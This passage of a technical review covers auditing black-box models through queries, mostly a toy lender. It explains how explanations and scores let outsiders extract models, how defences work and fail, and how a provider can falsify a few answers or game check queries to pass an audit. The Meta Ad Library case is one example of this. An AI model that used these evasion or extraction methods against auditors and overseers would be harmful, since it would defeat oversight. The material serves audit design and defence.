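Suppose the toy lender has 1,000 applicants in each group and approves 500 from group A and 300 from group B. To make the gap as wide as possible, it would approve the other 500 in group A and refuse the 300 it approved in group B, so N is 800. After an audit of 400 applicants, it can still widen the gap by 40 points, from 20 to 60. This assumes that the auditor queries only people whose answers the lender would want to change. A random sample of 400 would include only about 160 such people, and the lender could then widen the gap by about 64 points. With 10,000 applicants in each group and the same approval rates, the lender could still widen the gap by 76 points after even the best audit of 400.

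An audit set chosen only to block manipulation may give a misleading estimate of the gap. Verma and colleagues therefore also consider an auditor who takes half the audit set from each group and keeps the size of its gap within a set tolerance of the true size. With 1,000 applicants per group, 400 queries and a tolerance of 5 points, the room for manipulation rises from 40 points to 55.

These bounds are not very informative about simple models. When Verma and colleagues restricted the provider to logistic regression on the COMPAS data, little manipulation was possible after about 50 queries, because a linear rule that has to match 50 answers can change its gap only slightly. This protects the auditor, but it also makes the model easier to copy, since the same answers narrow a copyist's guesses just as much. The bounds also cover only one-off audits, and Verma and colleagues leave repeated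 audits and continuous monitoring to future work.

### Finishing an audit before a copy exists

In January 2026, *Audit Me If You Can* applied the idea of a version space to language models used as classifiers. Its method estimates the difference between two groups in how reliably the model scores positive cases above negative ones. It trains two small surrogate models that roughly match the scores seen so far, one with the largest group difference it can find and the other with the smallest. The auditor then queries the model on the inputs where the surrogates disagree most, retrains the surrogates, and repeats until their group differences are close.

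The first test used a hate-speech classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased. The second used GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial language model from OpenAI, to infer people's occupations from short biographies. The table compares the number of queries needed in each test with the number needed for stratified sampling, which draws at random within each group.

| Classifier | Error allowed | New method | Stratified sampling |
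|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Occupations (GPT-4.1-mini) | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Occupations (GPT-4.1-mini) | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving, a factor of 41, is uncertain because the 95% interval for stratified sampling in that row runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. The last row is not very informative either. The true differences for GPT-4.1-mini were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who guessed zero without making any queries would have been within 0.05.

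The surrogates began to imitate the audited model reliably only after about 500 to 750 queries. An audit that takes 144 or 340 queries can therefore finish before the auditor has a good copy of the model. This is possible because the surrogates only need to rank inputs by how useful they would be to query, which takes less accuracy than reproducing the model's scores.

Despite the experiment's results, someone might still use the recorded answers to help copy the model, by combining them with queries from elsewhere or training a better surrogate on them. The method offers a weaker guarantee than Yan and Zhang's exact version space. The true difference fell within the calculated range in more than 95% of cases for the hate-speech classifier, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which is a very different kind of model from the surrogates.

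### Identity leakage

Counting queries is a crude way to measure what an audit gives away, since a score can reveal much more than a label. Ajarra and Basu propose measuring identity leakage, the number of bits by which the answers reduce uncertainty about which model the provider has. If the hypothesis class starts with |H| equally likely models and |V| remain in the version space,

identity leakage = log₂(|H| / |V|).

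In their example, an audit narrows 1,000 candidate models to 20. It leaks log₂(50), or about 5.64, of the 9.97 bits needed to identify the model completely. In the earlier example with four candidates, the audit leaks one of the two bits needed.

This measure helps explain why scores reveal more than labels. A yes-or-no label can leak at most one bit on average, while a score printed to four decimal places can leak up to about 13. The 1,538 labels of a random audit leak at most 1,538 bits on average. A network with a million 16-bit parameters takes 16 million bits to store, although many settings of those parameters give the same or nearly the same answers.

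The main weakness of identity leakage is that it counts the models that remain but ignores how much they differ. If the last 20 candidates agree about 99% of applicants, any of them is a good copy. If they disagree about half of the applicants, the same 5.64 bits help a copyist much less. The result also depends on which models the auditor counted as candidates at the start. A provider that wants to know how well someone could imitate its model should therefore also measure the fidelity of a surrogate trained on the audit records.

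### Do audits enable theft?

The argument that audits enable theft has four premises:

1. An audit needs many answers.
2. Those answers are enough to make a useful copy.
3. Someone with access to the records would misuse them.
4. Ordinary customers could not obtain as much.

If all four are true, an audit exposes the provider to a theft that would not otherwise have been possible.

The number of answers an audit needs depends on its purpose. Two can be enough to prove that a feature affects decisions, and 193 per group are enough to estimate a gap between groups to within 10 points. More precise estimates and repeated audits need more answers. A monthly audit of 1,538 applicants would produce 18,456 answers in a year, and a certificate that had to remain valid after any later switch of model could require answers for most of the population. But the number of answers is a poor guide to the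 risk of reverse engineering, because even 21 scores can give away too much of a model.

Whether someone can build a useful copy from a model's answers depends on the model, the outputs and what they want the copy for. Scores from a logistic regression are enough to recover the whole model. A thousand or so labels are enough to closely approximate a linear classifier, but not a large network. Even a faithful copy may be of little use to a rival lender, because it reproduces the original's mistakes, and the rival may be able to train a better model on its own repayment records. The copy would be more useful to someone who wanted to coach applicants on how to get approved.

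The risk of misuse depends on who holds the audit records. A regulator has little reason to compete with a lender, and a contract can forbid a hired auditor from reusing the model's answers. The published result is usually a few rates or ratios, which are not enough to reconstruct a model of any complexity. The provider still has some reason to worry, because a hired auditor may also work for its competitors, and anyone's files can be stolen. Yadav and colleagues accept this concern as legitimate, since an efficient auditor has to learn part of the hidden model. These risks come from how people store and share the records, so a provider can reduce them without limiting what the auditor sees.

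Ordinary customers of many commercial services can already get answers in bulk. Any paying customer of Amazon's service had the access that Tramèr and colleagues used to copy models. A company that sells millions of answers a day reveals little more by giving an auditor a few thousand. Lenders, employers and courts are much less likely to offer such access. A loan applicant normally gets one decision about one real application and cannot try out a thousand invented ones. For systems like these, an audit may be the only time an outsider gets answers in bulk.

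The argument is therefore strongest against an audit of a lender that uses a simple formula, gives the auditor scores, and does not answer bulk queries from anyone else. Even this lender would gain little by capping the number of queries, because the auditor would need far fewer queries to copy the formula from scores than to estimate the gap by random sampling. The lender would protect itself better by withholding the scores or controlling who keeps the records.

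## What explanations add and what they leak

Scores reveal more about a model than labels do, and explanations can reveal more than scores. Explanations are the usual remedy for outputs that are hard to interpret, but a provider that adds them may make its model easier to reverse engineer.

### Ways of explaining an answer

A counterfactual explanation gives the closest input that would have received a different answer. The toy lender refuses an applicant with income 0 and debt 1. The nearest point on its approval line is income 0.2 and debt 0.9, so the lender could tell the applicant that slightly more income and slightly less debt would have led to approval.

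Feature attributions divide the responsibility for an output among the features. SHAP, one of the two best-known methods, uses a rule from game theory to split the difference between an applicant's output and the average output. Suppose the lender's average applicant has income 0 and debt 0, which gives an average z of 0.5. An applicant with income 1 and debt 1 has a z of 1.5. SHAP assigns +2 to income and −1 to debt, which add up to the difference of 1. The other method, LIME, creates many variations of one applicant and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for them. The formula approximates the model near that applicant and may be wrong elsewhere.

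A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average output across a population changes with one feature. To draw one for debt, an auditor sets everyone's debt to 0, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this at other levels of debt. An individual conditional expectation plot has a separate line for each person instead of the average. Auditors can also train a small decision tree as a surrogate for the model and read its rules as a summary of the model's.

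An auditor can compute all of these from ordinary queries, and the results reveal nothing about the model that the answers to those queries did not already contain. However, they can require many queries: a partial dependence plot with ten levels of debt and 400 applicants takes 4,000.

If the provider supplies the explanation, the auditor does not need to make those queries, and the provider can use the model's internals to produce it. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, points out that a single request for a LIME or SHAP explanation may make the provider's server run the model many times. An answer with an explanation can therefore contain far more information than an ordinary answer.

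### What supplied explanations save an auditor

Yadav and colleagues studied how much supplied explanations help an auditor who wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature.

For a linear classifier, one counterfactual is enough to show whether a feature affects decisions. The shortest path from an applicant to the decision boundary, which leads to the counterfactual, is perpendicular to the boundary, so the change in each feature is proportional to that feature's weight. If the counterfactual leaves debt unchanged, debt has no weight and cannot affect any decision. Random testing cannot prove this, however many pairs the auditor tries.

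Anchor explanations are less dependable. An anchor is a range of inputs around the applicant for which the answer stays the same, such as incomes from 0.5 to 1.5 with debts below 1. If a linear classifier's boundary passes through the origin, multiplying every feature by the same positive number never changes the answer, so a truthful anchor that covers only those multiples gives the auditor no information beyond the label. In the worst case, an audit with anchors therefore takes about as many queries as one without. But in an experiment on census income data, typical anchors let the auditor estimate the model's weights more accurately with less than half the queries.

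For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path, meaning the tests that the tree applied on the way to its answer. The auditor looks for the feature on the path and, if it is not there, changes the input to send it down another branch. Yadav and colleagues compared this with random testing, averaging over 1,000 runs:

| Data and feature | Tree depth | Nodes in the tree | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
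|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (Adult), gender | 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit default, sex | 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the path method, because random testing ended only when a change in the feature changed an answer, while the path method ended as soon as the feature appeared on a path. A tree can test an applicant's sex and still give the same answer on both branches, so an auditor who needs proof of an effect should also test a pair of inputs that differ only in sex. If the feature appears nowhere in the tree, the auditor may have to explore every branch to establish that, and will then have a copy of the whole tree.

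### Copying a model from counterfactuals

The counterfactual that tells an auditor whether the toy lender uses debt also gives away the lender's rule. Suppose an outsider knows only that the rule is linear, and asks about an applicant with income 1 and debt 0. The lender approves the applicant and reports that the nearest point on the boundary is income 0 and debt 0.5. Subtracting the second point from the first gives (1, −0.5), which is the direction of the weights. The formula must equal zero at the boundary point, so the offset is 0.25. The outsider's copy approves an applicant when

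income − 0.5·debt + 0.25

is above zero. This is exactly half of the lender's z, so the copy approves the same people, although it cannot reproduce the lender's scores. One explained answer has done the work of three scores or 24 labels.

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that one counterfactual is enough to extract a linear model with any number of features if the provider uses a smooth measure of distance, such as straight-line distance. One is not always enough if the provider measures distance by adding up the changes in each feature. For the same applicant, the lender would then report income −0.25 and debt 0, which is a point on the line but does not give its slope. The paper's method for such distances uses one more counterfactual than there are features, or 21 for a model with 20 features.

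Changing the distance measure protects the lender but makes the auditor's job harder. The new counterfactual leaves debt unchanged even though debt affects the lender's decisions, so the auditor can no longer determine with one query whether debt matters.

Otto and colleagues also consider robust counterfactuals, which still hold if the applicant's details change slightly. These give a linear model only a little more protection. If the distance function is smooth, an outsider who knows the safety margin needs one robust counterfactual and one label to reconstruct the model.

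Counterfactuals can also expose more complicated models. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) gives a method for copying decision trees and random forests, which combine the answers of many trees. The attacker queries the centre of the input range and asks for the nearest point with a different answer. This counterfactual shows where the model splits on some feature. The attacker divides the range there and repeats the process in each part until no part contains a counterfactual.

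Copying forests trained on the COMPAS data this way took an average of 74 queries for 5 trees, 148 for 50 trees and 130 for 100 trees. Each copy gave the same answer as the original on every possible input. The researchers also tested two older methods, which train surrogates on counterfactuals, with 3,000 queries each. Those surrogates matched the forests on 98% to 100% of inputs, with no guarantee about the rest.

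The forests were easy to reverse-engineer because the data had only five features, three of them yes-or-no. In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. The attacker must also be able to ask for the nearest counterfactual within a chosen region, which few real services allow.

Less exact counterfactuals are still useful for training a surrogate. *SoK* cites an attack by Aïvodji and colleagues that reached about 93% fidelity on census data with 1,000 queries, although the attacker knew only each feature's individual distribution. Khouna and colleagues found that approximate counterfactuals often trained better surrogates than the nearest ones did, probably because the approximate ones were more varied.

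### Copying a model from gradients and attributions

Some explanations of image classifiers highlight the pixels that most affect the answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes. For the toy lender's z, the gradient is (2, −1) at every input, so a single gradient reveals both weights.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their method resembles the search for bends in a network's output, but gradients make each bend much easier to use. In the version of the toy lender that penalises debts above 1, the gradient is (2, −1) when debt is below 1 and (2, −4) when it is above 1. The difference, (0, −3), comes from the penalty term. Milli and colleagues look for such jumps along a line through the input space, recover one neuron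 from each, and use further queries to determine the signs. For a network with h neurons, this takes on the order of h·log h queries, regardless of the number of features. Without gradients, the attacker has to estimate each gradient from ordinary outputs, which multiplies the number of queries by roughly the number of features.

Milli and colleagues trained copies to match the original model's gradients as well as its outputs. A copy of a convolutional network for handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. For the same type of network trained on small photographs, the figures were 100 and 10,000. Using gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold for two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18. Averaging the gradients over noisy versions of the input made practically no difference to the attack.

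Attributions such as LIME and SHAP seem to help attackers less, at least as used in Autolycus, a well-known attack. Autolycus varies the features that the explanation ranks highest and trains a surrogate on the classifier's outputs. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with a version that chooses features at random, using six datasets and five kinds of model. On average, the surrogates' fidelity was 0.2 percentage points lower with SHAP's ranking than with random choice, and 0.6 points lower with LIME's. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

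LIME also sorts numerical features into ranges and returns the edges of those ranges. Attackers who used the edges to choose queries raised fidelity by up to 41 points. But by default the edges are quartiles of LIME's background data, so they contain no information about the model. Attackers who calculated quartiles from their own data did just as well. The provider's edges were clearly better, by about 5 points, only when the attacker's data lacked most of the classes.

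Magara and colleagues tested the rankings of attributions rather than their values, so these results do not show that attributions are safe to release. The toy lender's SHAP values of +2 and −1 are each a weight multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average. Anyone who knows the averages can divide by that distance to recover the weights.

### Explanations that mislead

An explanation can leak information and still mislead the auditor about the model. Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, simulated 2,000 job seekers whose chance of getting an interview rose with age for one gender and fell with age for the other. A partial dependence plot for age averages the two trends, so they partly cancel out. Separate plots for each gender show both trends, but the auditor has to think to draw them.

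Hansen and Loftus also trained a model whose only input was experience. In the simulation, experience depended on age and gender, so the model could pass on earlier disadvantages. A plot of the model's inputs cannot show this because age and gender are not among them. Also, 63% of one gender applied but only 23% of the other, so a plot based on applicants may misrepresent job seekers as a whole.

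Hansen and Loftus question whether auditors should use any explanation method that relies only on inputs and outputs. Their examples support a narrower conclusion, because an auditor can find the opposing age trends by splitting the data, but needs information from outside the model to recognise a proxy or a skewed pool of applicants.

A more basic limit is that attributions may not show how a score would change if an input changed. Suppose a lender's score depends only on age, and a 40-year-old applicant scores 0.6, which is also the average. SHAP gives age an attribution of zero for this applicant because the score does not differ from the average. The attribution would be zero whether the score fell to 0.2 at age 41 or rose to 0.9.

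In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that someone who sees only the attributions from SHAP, Integrated Gradients or a similar method cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the output responds to a feature. This holds if the model could be any member of a flexible class, such as reasonably large neural networks. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from a positive attribution that raising the feature raises the output, or from a zero attribution that the model ignores the feature. The paper quotes a study of clinical trials that made the second inference, taking attributions near zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

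The theorem describes the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found such errors in experiments on eight standard datasets. Attributions do describe linear models correctly. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then querying the model repeatedly. An auditor who wants to know how the output for the 40-year-old would change at 41 can change the age and query the model again.

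The provider may also have a reason to supply misleading explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, give the example of a company that screens job applications and wants to appear fair. The company controls both the model and the explanation method, and earlier research has shown that people can manipulate current explanation tools to produce the results they want. Such a company could discriminate while giving acceptable reasons for its decisions.

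### Checking a supplied explanation

Auditors can check some explanations by querying the model. For an anchor, Yadav and colleagues suggest sampling inputs from the range it covers and counting how many get the stated answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating that share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 queries per anchor. Without explanations, an auditor can detect a feature that affects 5% of pairs of inputs with the same confidence by testing 59 random pairs, or 118 queries. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise auditors who distrust the provider to ignore its anchors and test the model directly.

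A lender that offers a counterfactual claims that the new input gets a different answer and that no closer input does. An auditor can check the first claim with one query, and the second by sampling points closer to the applicant and looking for one with the different answer. Suppose the toy lender uses straight-line distance but tries to conceal the role of debt by claiming that the nearest counterfactual to income 1 and debt 0 is income −0.25 and debt 0. About 2% of the points closer than this are on the refusal side of the line, so the auditor would have a 95% chance of exposing the false claim with 150 random queries. With 20 features and the same distances from the applicant to the decision boundary and to the claimed counterfactual, only about four in a billion of the closer points would expose it.

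Testing the feature directly is again much cheaper, since two queries that differ only in debt can prove that debt matters.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider people who cannot choose their queries, such as loan applicants who pool their decisions and explanations. If an explanation describes the model only near one applicant, the group can check it only if other members fall in the same region. With many features, these regions are often tiny. If a region contains one applicant in a million, a pool of a million people would have about one other person in it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that such groups cannot verify explanations of complex models. An auditor who can invent inputs inside the region has an easier task, but still needs many queries for each explanation.

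### Surrogates as audit tools

An auditor who distrusts the provider's explanations can build a surrogate model and inspect that instead. The auditor can see the surrogate's weights or branches and run it without further queries to the provider. Providers regard this technique, called model extraction, as a threat, but auditors can use it to make the outputs easier to interpret.

*Data Mining with Algorithmic Transparency*, by Zhou, Alufaisan and Kantarcioglu, presents a method for querying a model and approximating it with a decision tree. The method chooses inputs whose answers are hard to predict but unlikely to add branches to the tree, which keeps the tree small enough to read. In one test, the models had been trained on 686 examples to detect forged banknotes. With fewer than 70 queries, the method produced trees with a handful of leaves that agreed with those models more than 90% of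 the time.

A surrogate with 90% fidelity may not be accurate enough to measure a gap between groups. By Yan and Zhang's bound, the measured gap could be off by as much as 50 percentage points if the smaller group makes up 20% of the population.

A surrogate with very high fidelity can still miss the rule that matters most. Suppose a lender uses the toy formula but refuses everyone over 70. If these people make up 3% of applicants and the formula would approve half of them, a surrogate that misses the age rule still agrees with the lender on 98.5% of applicants. An auditor who read that surrogate would conclude that the lender ignores age.

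A surrogate can also match the original model on real applicants while relying on a different feature. When postcode and group membership are strongly correlated, a surrogate tree might split on postcode even though the original model uses group membership. The two models would differ mainly on unusual combinations of postcode and group, which rarely appear in ordinary test data. Khouna and colleagues therefore measured fidelity both on real records and on inputs drawn evenly from the whole input range.

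An auditor who finds a suspicious branch in a surrogate can confirm it by sending the original model a few pairs of inputs. A rule the surrogate missed is harder to catch, so the auditor should also measure fidelity within each group and on unusual combinations of features.

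## What happens when providers restrict or alter outputs

Providers that fear copying can give less detail, limit queries or deliberately return some wrong answers. An auditor who uses the same service as everyone else gets the same restricted or altered outputs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) distinguishes defences that prevent extraction, defences that detect it in progress, and methods for proving afterwards that a suspect model is a copy.

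### Labels and rounded scores

When a provider withholds scores, copying a logistic regression takes about 50 times as many queries, but 24 labels are still enough to copy the toy lender's rule. The auditor can still measure the approval gap, but can no longer measure anything that depends on scores, such as how narrowly an applicant missed approval or whether 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 repay.

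A milder option is to round the scores. Suppose the toy lender rounds to two decimals. The three scores that revealed its formula become 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, and their log-odds are 0.49, 2.44 and −0.49. Solving the same equations gives a weight on income of 1.95 instead of 2. The last column of the table is calculated for incomes and debts that are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

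| Scores printed to | Income weight | Debt weight | Offset | Applicants the copy decides differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | None |
| Two decimals | 1.95 | −0.98 | 0.49 | 4 in 10,000 |
| One decimal | 1.79 | −0.81 | 0.41 | 1.3% |

Rounding to two decimals shrinks all three numbers by nearly the same proportion, so the approval line hardly moves. The outsider can reduce the remaining error with more queries.

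Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding the scores of multiclass logistic regressions to four or five decimals did not weaken their attack. Rounding to two or three decimals did, but the attack still worked far better than copying the model from labels alone. Rounding protected decision trees better, because it makes different leaves share a score. Three or four decimals severely hampered the attack on most of the classification trees tested. *ES Attack* (2020) found that rounding to two decimals did not protect deep networks, and that even rounding to one decimal only weakened the attack.

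Rounding disrupts the original method for recovering a neural network's exact weights, which depends on tiny differences between outputs. But other methods can recover weights from labels alone, so *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) concludes that limiting precision does not generally prevent this kind of extraction.

Rounding scores to two decimals barely hinders an auditor. Suppose the lender secretly adds 0.01 to z for members of group A. Near the approval line, this raises the score by 0.0025, which changes the rounded score in about a quarter of pairs of applications that differ only in group. A few dozen such pairs would almost certainly reveal the adjustment.

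### Scores altered to mislead copyists

*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) describes a method that falsifies a classifier's scores without changing its top label. The method uses a small stand-in for the copyist's model to estimate which false probabilities would most harm a copy, then shifts the scores in that direction, up to a chosen strength.

Surrogates trained on the altered scores lost 13 to 30 percentage points of accuracy on three datasets of small images. An existing defence that the method builds on often changed the label. At one setting, it reduced the surrogate's accuracy by 5.9 percentage points and the accuracy of the provider's own service by 12.2.

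Someone copying the model can get around the new method by ignoring the scores and training on the labels. On one dataset, that copy was 29.7 points more accurate than one trained on the altered scores. The method therefore protects the model about as well as withholding the scores would.

Ullah and Khojasteh say that legitimate users lose nothing, but they assume that these users read only the top label. Many auditors need the scores. With the margin used in the experiments, the toy lender could report a score of 0.51 for the applicant whose true score is 0.82. An auditor would wrongly conclude that this applicant had barely qualified, and any check of whether scores match repayment rates would be meaningless. An employer who interviewed everyone such a tool scored above 0.8 would also pick the wrong people. Auditors are therefore better off if a provider openly withholds its scores than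 if it secretly falsifies them.

### Query limits

A cap on queries can hinder an auditor more than someone trying to copy the model. Suppose the toy lender allows each client 100 queries. An auditor who uses 50 queries on each group can estimate the 20-point gap only to within about 19 points, with 95% confidence. Copying the lender's model takes only three scores, or 24 labels. The cap would be effective against copying a large neural network, which takes far more than 100 queries.

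People trying to copy a model can also open more accounts, while an auditor who works under their own name has one. The campaign against Claude that Anthropic described used about 24,000 accounts.

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes instead that the user's computer solve a puzzle before it can read the answer to a query. The puzzle gets harder as the user's queries reveal more about the model. This multiplied the computing effort by up to 100 for people trying to copy the model, but by no more than about two for regular users. An auditor who submits a random sample of real applications would probably face only the smaller increase. An auditor who picks the most informative queries, in order to need fewer of them, would look more like a copyist and face harder puzzles.

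### Detecting unusual queries

Some defences look for signs of copying in the queries. PRADA, a widely tested detector, measures the distances between the queries from one account and raises an alarm if they do not follow a normal distribution. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) reports five tests of PRADA on traffic to text models. PRADA raised false alarms on 3% to 7% of ordinary traffic. It detected between 21% and 100% of attacks, depending on the test, when all the queries came from a copyist, but never more than about 11% when only 5% of the queries did.

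PRADA also fails when someone copying a model spreads the queries over many accounts, according to *FlowGuard* (2026), a study of systems that detect intrusions into energy networks. Another detector, FDINet, worked against queries from multiple accounts but had a false-positive rate of 53%. FlowGuard's own method blocks any query that would be unlikely among legitimate ones.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested ten defences for language models. Two of the three query detectors recognised an attack that generated its questions from templates and follow-ups. The detectors mostly missed an attack that took its questions from existing collections, because those questions looked like ordinary use.

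Systems that detect model extraction may also flag auditors, whose queries often look artificial. An auditor may send hundreds of pairs of applications that are identical except for one entry, or invent applicants who would be rare in real life. Oversampling a small group can also look suspicious. *D-ADD* (2025) treats honest users who ask about only some of a model's classes as a harder case for detectors than users whose queries resemble the training data. Sock puppet audits, in which programs imitate many ordinary users, may also trigger systems that look for coordinated accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) notes that honest groups of accounts acting together are a known source of error for such systems.

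The provider could exempt the auditor's account from monitoring, but it would then know which queries came from the audit and could answer them differently from other users' queries.

Checking suspected copies of a model after the fact would interfere less with audits than restricting or altering outputs. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested one method that compares a suspect model's behaviour with the original's. It leaves all the provider's answers unchanged, so it does not affect audits, but it did not reliably distinguish copies from unrelated models.

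### Deliberately wrong labels

Eidem and Jacobson (2018), in *Preventing reverse engineering of black-box classifiers*, propose that a service return a "near-true" label instead of the true one for a small fraction of queries. For example, an image service might label a husky as a malamute. A lender that only approves or refuses applications has no near-true label, so it could alter an output only by returning the wrong decision.

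Suppose the toy lender reverses each answer with a probability of 10%. Group A's approval rate stays at 50%, because as many approvals as refusals change. Group B's rises from 30% to 34%, since 3% of its applicants lose an approval and 7% gain one. The auditor now measures a gap of 16 points instead of 20. In general, reversing a share p of answers at random multiplies the gap by

1 − 2p.

An auditor will underestimate the gap without knowing p. If p is known, the auditor can divide by this factor to recover the true gap, although the estimate will be less precise.

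The noise does more damage to tests on pairs of applications that differ only in group membership. Without noise, a single pair with different answers proves that group membership matters. But the noise causes 18% of these pairs to get different answers even if the lender ignores group membership. If the lender draws new noise for every query, the auditor can repeat each query and take the majority answer, but so can someone trying to copy the model. If the lender always gives the same wrong answer to the same input, repeating queries helps neither of them.

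The protection may not justify this drawback. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested several extraction methods against networks that returned only labels and changed 10% of them. The noise made the service less accurate but did not stop the paper's own method from copying it.

Noise also gives a dishonest provider an excuse for altering its answers during an audit. If an auditor learns that the lender refused a real customer but approved the same application in the audit, the lender can blame the noise it adds to prevent copying. Random noise would affect both groups and reverse answers in both directions, while a lender hiding a gap would mainly add approvals for group B or remove them from group A. But an auditor who has found only one or two wrong answers cannot tell these patterns apart. A provider that uses noise should therefore tell the auditor in advance how often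 it changes answers, and keep a log of the changes.

### False answers and check queries

A provider needs very few false answers to hide a small disparity. Godinot and colleagues prove that if the true gap on the audit set is d, the tolerance is ε, and the smaller group has n_min members in the audit set, the provider must change at least

(d − ε) · n_min

answers to pass, rounded up to a whole number. Each changed answer moves one group's approval rate by one divided by the size of that group, so changes in the smaller group have the most effect.

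With 400 queries divided equally between two groups, n_min is 200, so a provider must change two answers to hide one percentage point of the gap. The toy lender's gap on the audit set was 23 points and the tolerance was 10, so the lender would have to change 26 answers to hide the excess 13 points. If only 40 of the 400 applicants came from group B, six changes would be enough.

The auditor can try to catch false answers by including check queries, for which the auditor already knows the true answer. For a lender, these might be applications from real customers who have shared their decision letters. If the provider changes m of n answers and the auditor includes k check queries, the chance that at least one check exposes a change is

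1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k.

Here q is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a check query. A provider that recognises one can answer it truthfully and lie in answer to other queries.

Suppose the auditor has 20 check queries and the provider cannot recognise any of them, so q is 1. If the provider changes two of 400 answers, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. If it changes 26, the chance is about 74%. Check queries are therefore much more likely to catch large deceptions than small ones. To have a 95% chance of catching two changes, the auditor would need to know the true answers for 311 of the 400 applicants, which would make the audit largely unnecessary.

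Larger audits do not necessarily solve the problem. Godinot and colleagues considered providers that wanted to hide half of the gap between groups. In their COMPAS data, the gap by race was 16.4 points in an audit of 1,389 people. By their formulas, a provider would need about 39 false answers to hide half of it, and 50 unrecognised check queries would catch at least one of them about 76% of the time. In a hate-speech dataset, the gap between languages was only 0.8 points, and the smaller group made up 8% of the audit set. A provider would need six or seven false answers out of 18,225 to hide half of that gap, and 50 check queries would catch any of them less than 2% of the time.

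Deliberate noise makes check queries harder to interpret. Suppose an honest lender reverses 1% of its answers at random to deter copying. An auditor who sends 20 check queries will then get at least one wrong answer about 18% of the time. That is nearly twice the rate for the dishonest lender that changed two answers, so an auditor who treated every wrong answer as proof of cheating would accuse the honest lender more often than the dishonest one.

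To answer an auditor differently from other users, a provider also has to know which queries are the auditor's, so an auditor can protect the audit by hiding its queries in a larger set. Even if the provider answers every audit query truthfully, the results don't show how a model it switches to afterwards behaves.

### Meta and the Japanese regulators' searches

A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2025), describes how a company responded to an overseer's queries. The case involves a searchable archive rather than a classifier, but the overseer faces a similar difficulty. Meta's Ad Library lets anyone search the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to internal documents reviewed by Reuters, Meta realised in 2024 that Japanese regulators were searching the library as a "simple test" of how well the company was tackling scams. Meta feared that Japan would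 require it to verify every advertiser's identity. Staff estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce Meta's revenue by up to 4.8%.

Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scam advertisements. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted advertisements that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". By the end of the effort, staff had found fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days. Japan did not impose the verification rule, and Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators elsewhere.

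Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that removing scam advertisements from the library was not misleading because it also removes them from Meta's platforms, so fewer scams in the library means fewer on the platforms. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year. When Reuters published an earlier article based on internal documents, Stone said the documents "present a selective view", as quoted in *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, the Pulitzer Prizes' page on the reporters' 2026 beat reporting prize for their coverage of Meta.

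Stone is right about the deleted advertisements but does not answer the objection about measurement. Suppose a platform has 1,000 scam advertisements, and the regulator's usual searches find 100 of them. If the company deletes those 100, users are slightly better off, but the regulator's searches now find none, although 900 remain. Every search result is accurate, so check queries would not reveal the problem. A regulator could reduce this problem by changing the search terms often and by collecting advertisements from ordinary users' screens.

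In December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's handling of scam advertisements breached the EU's Digital Services Act, and Meta could face a large fine (AsiaOne, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026).

### Contract terms and legal protection for auditors

Many services' terms of use forbid automated queries, false accounts or reverse engineering. US federal trade-secret law does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret, which gives providers a reason to forbid it by contract. A broad ban could also cover an auditor who trains a surrogate model only to inspect it. Such terms deter auditors more than they deter people who copy models, because auditors publish their findings under their own names. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising,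 saying their data collection broke its rules.

Auditors in the United States now have less reason to fear prosecution. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fictitious profiles on hiring websites to test for discrimination. A federal court concluded that breaking a website's terms in this way would not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges merely for creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites. A company can still close an auditor's account or sue for breach of contract.

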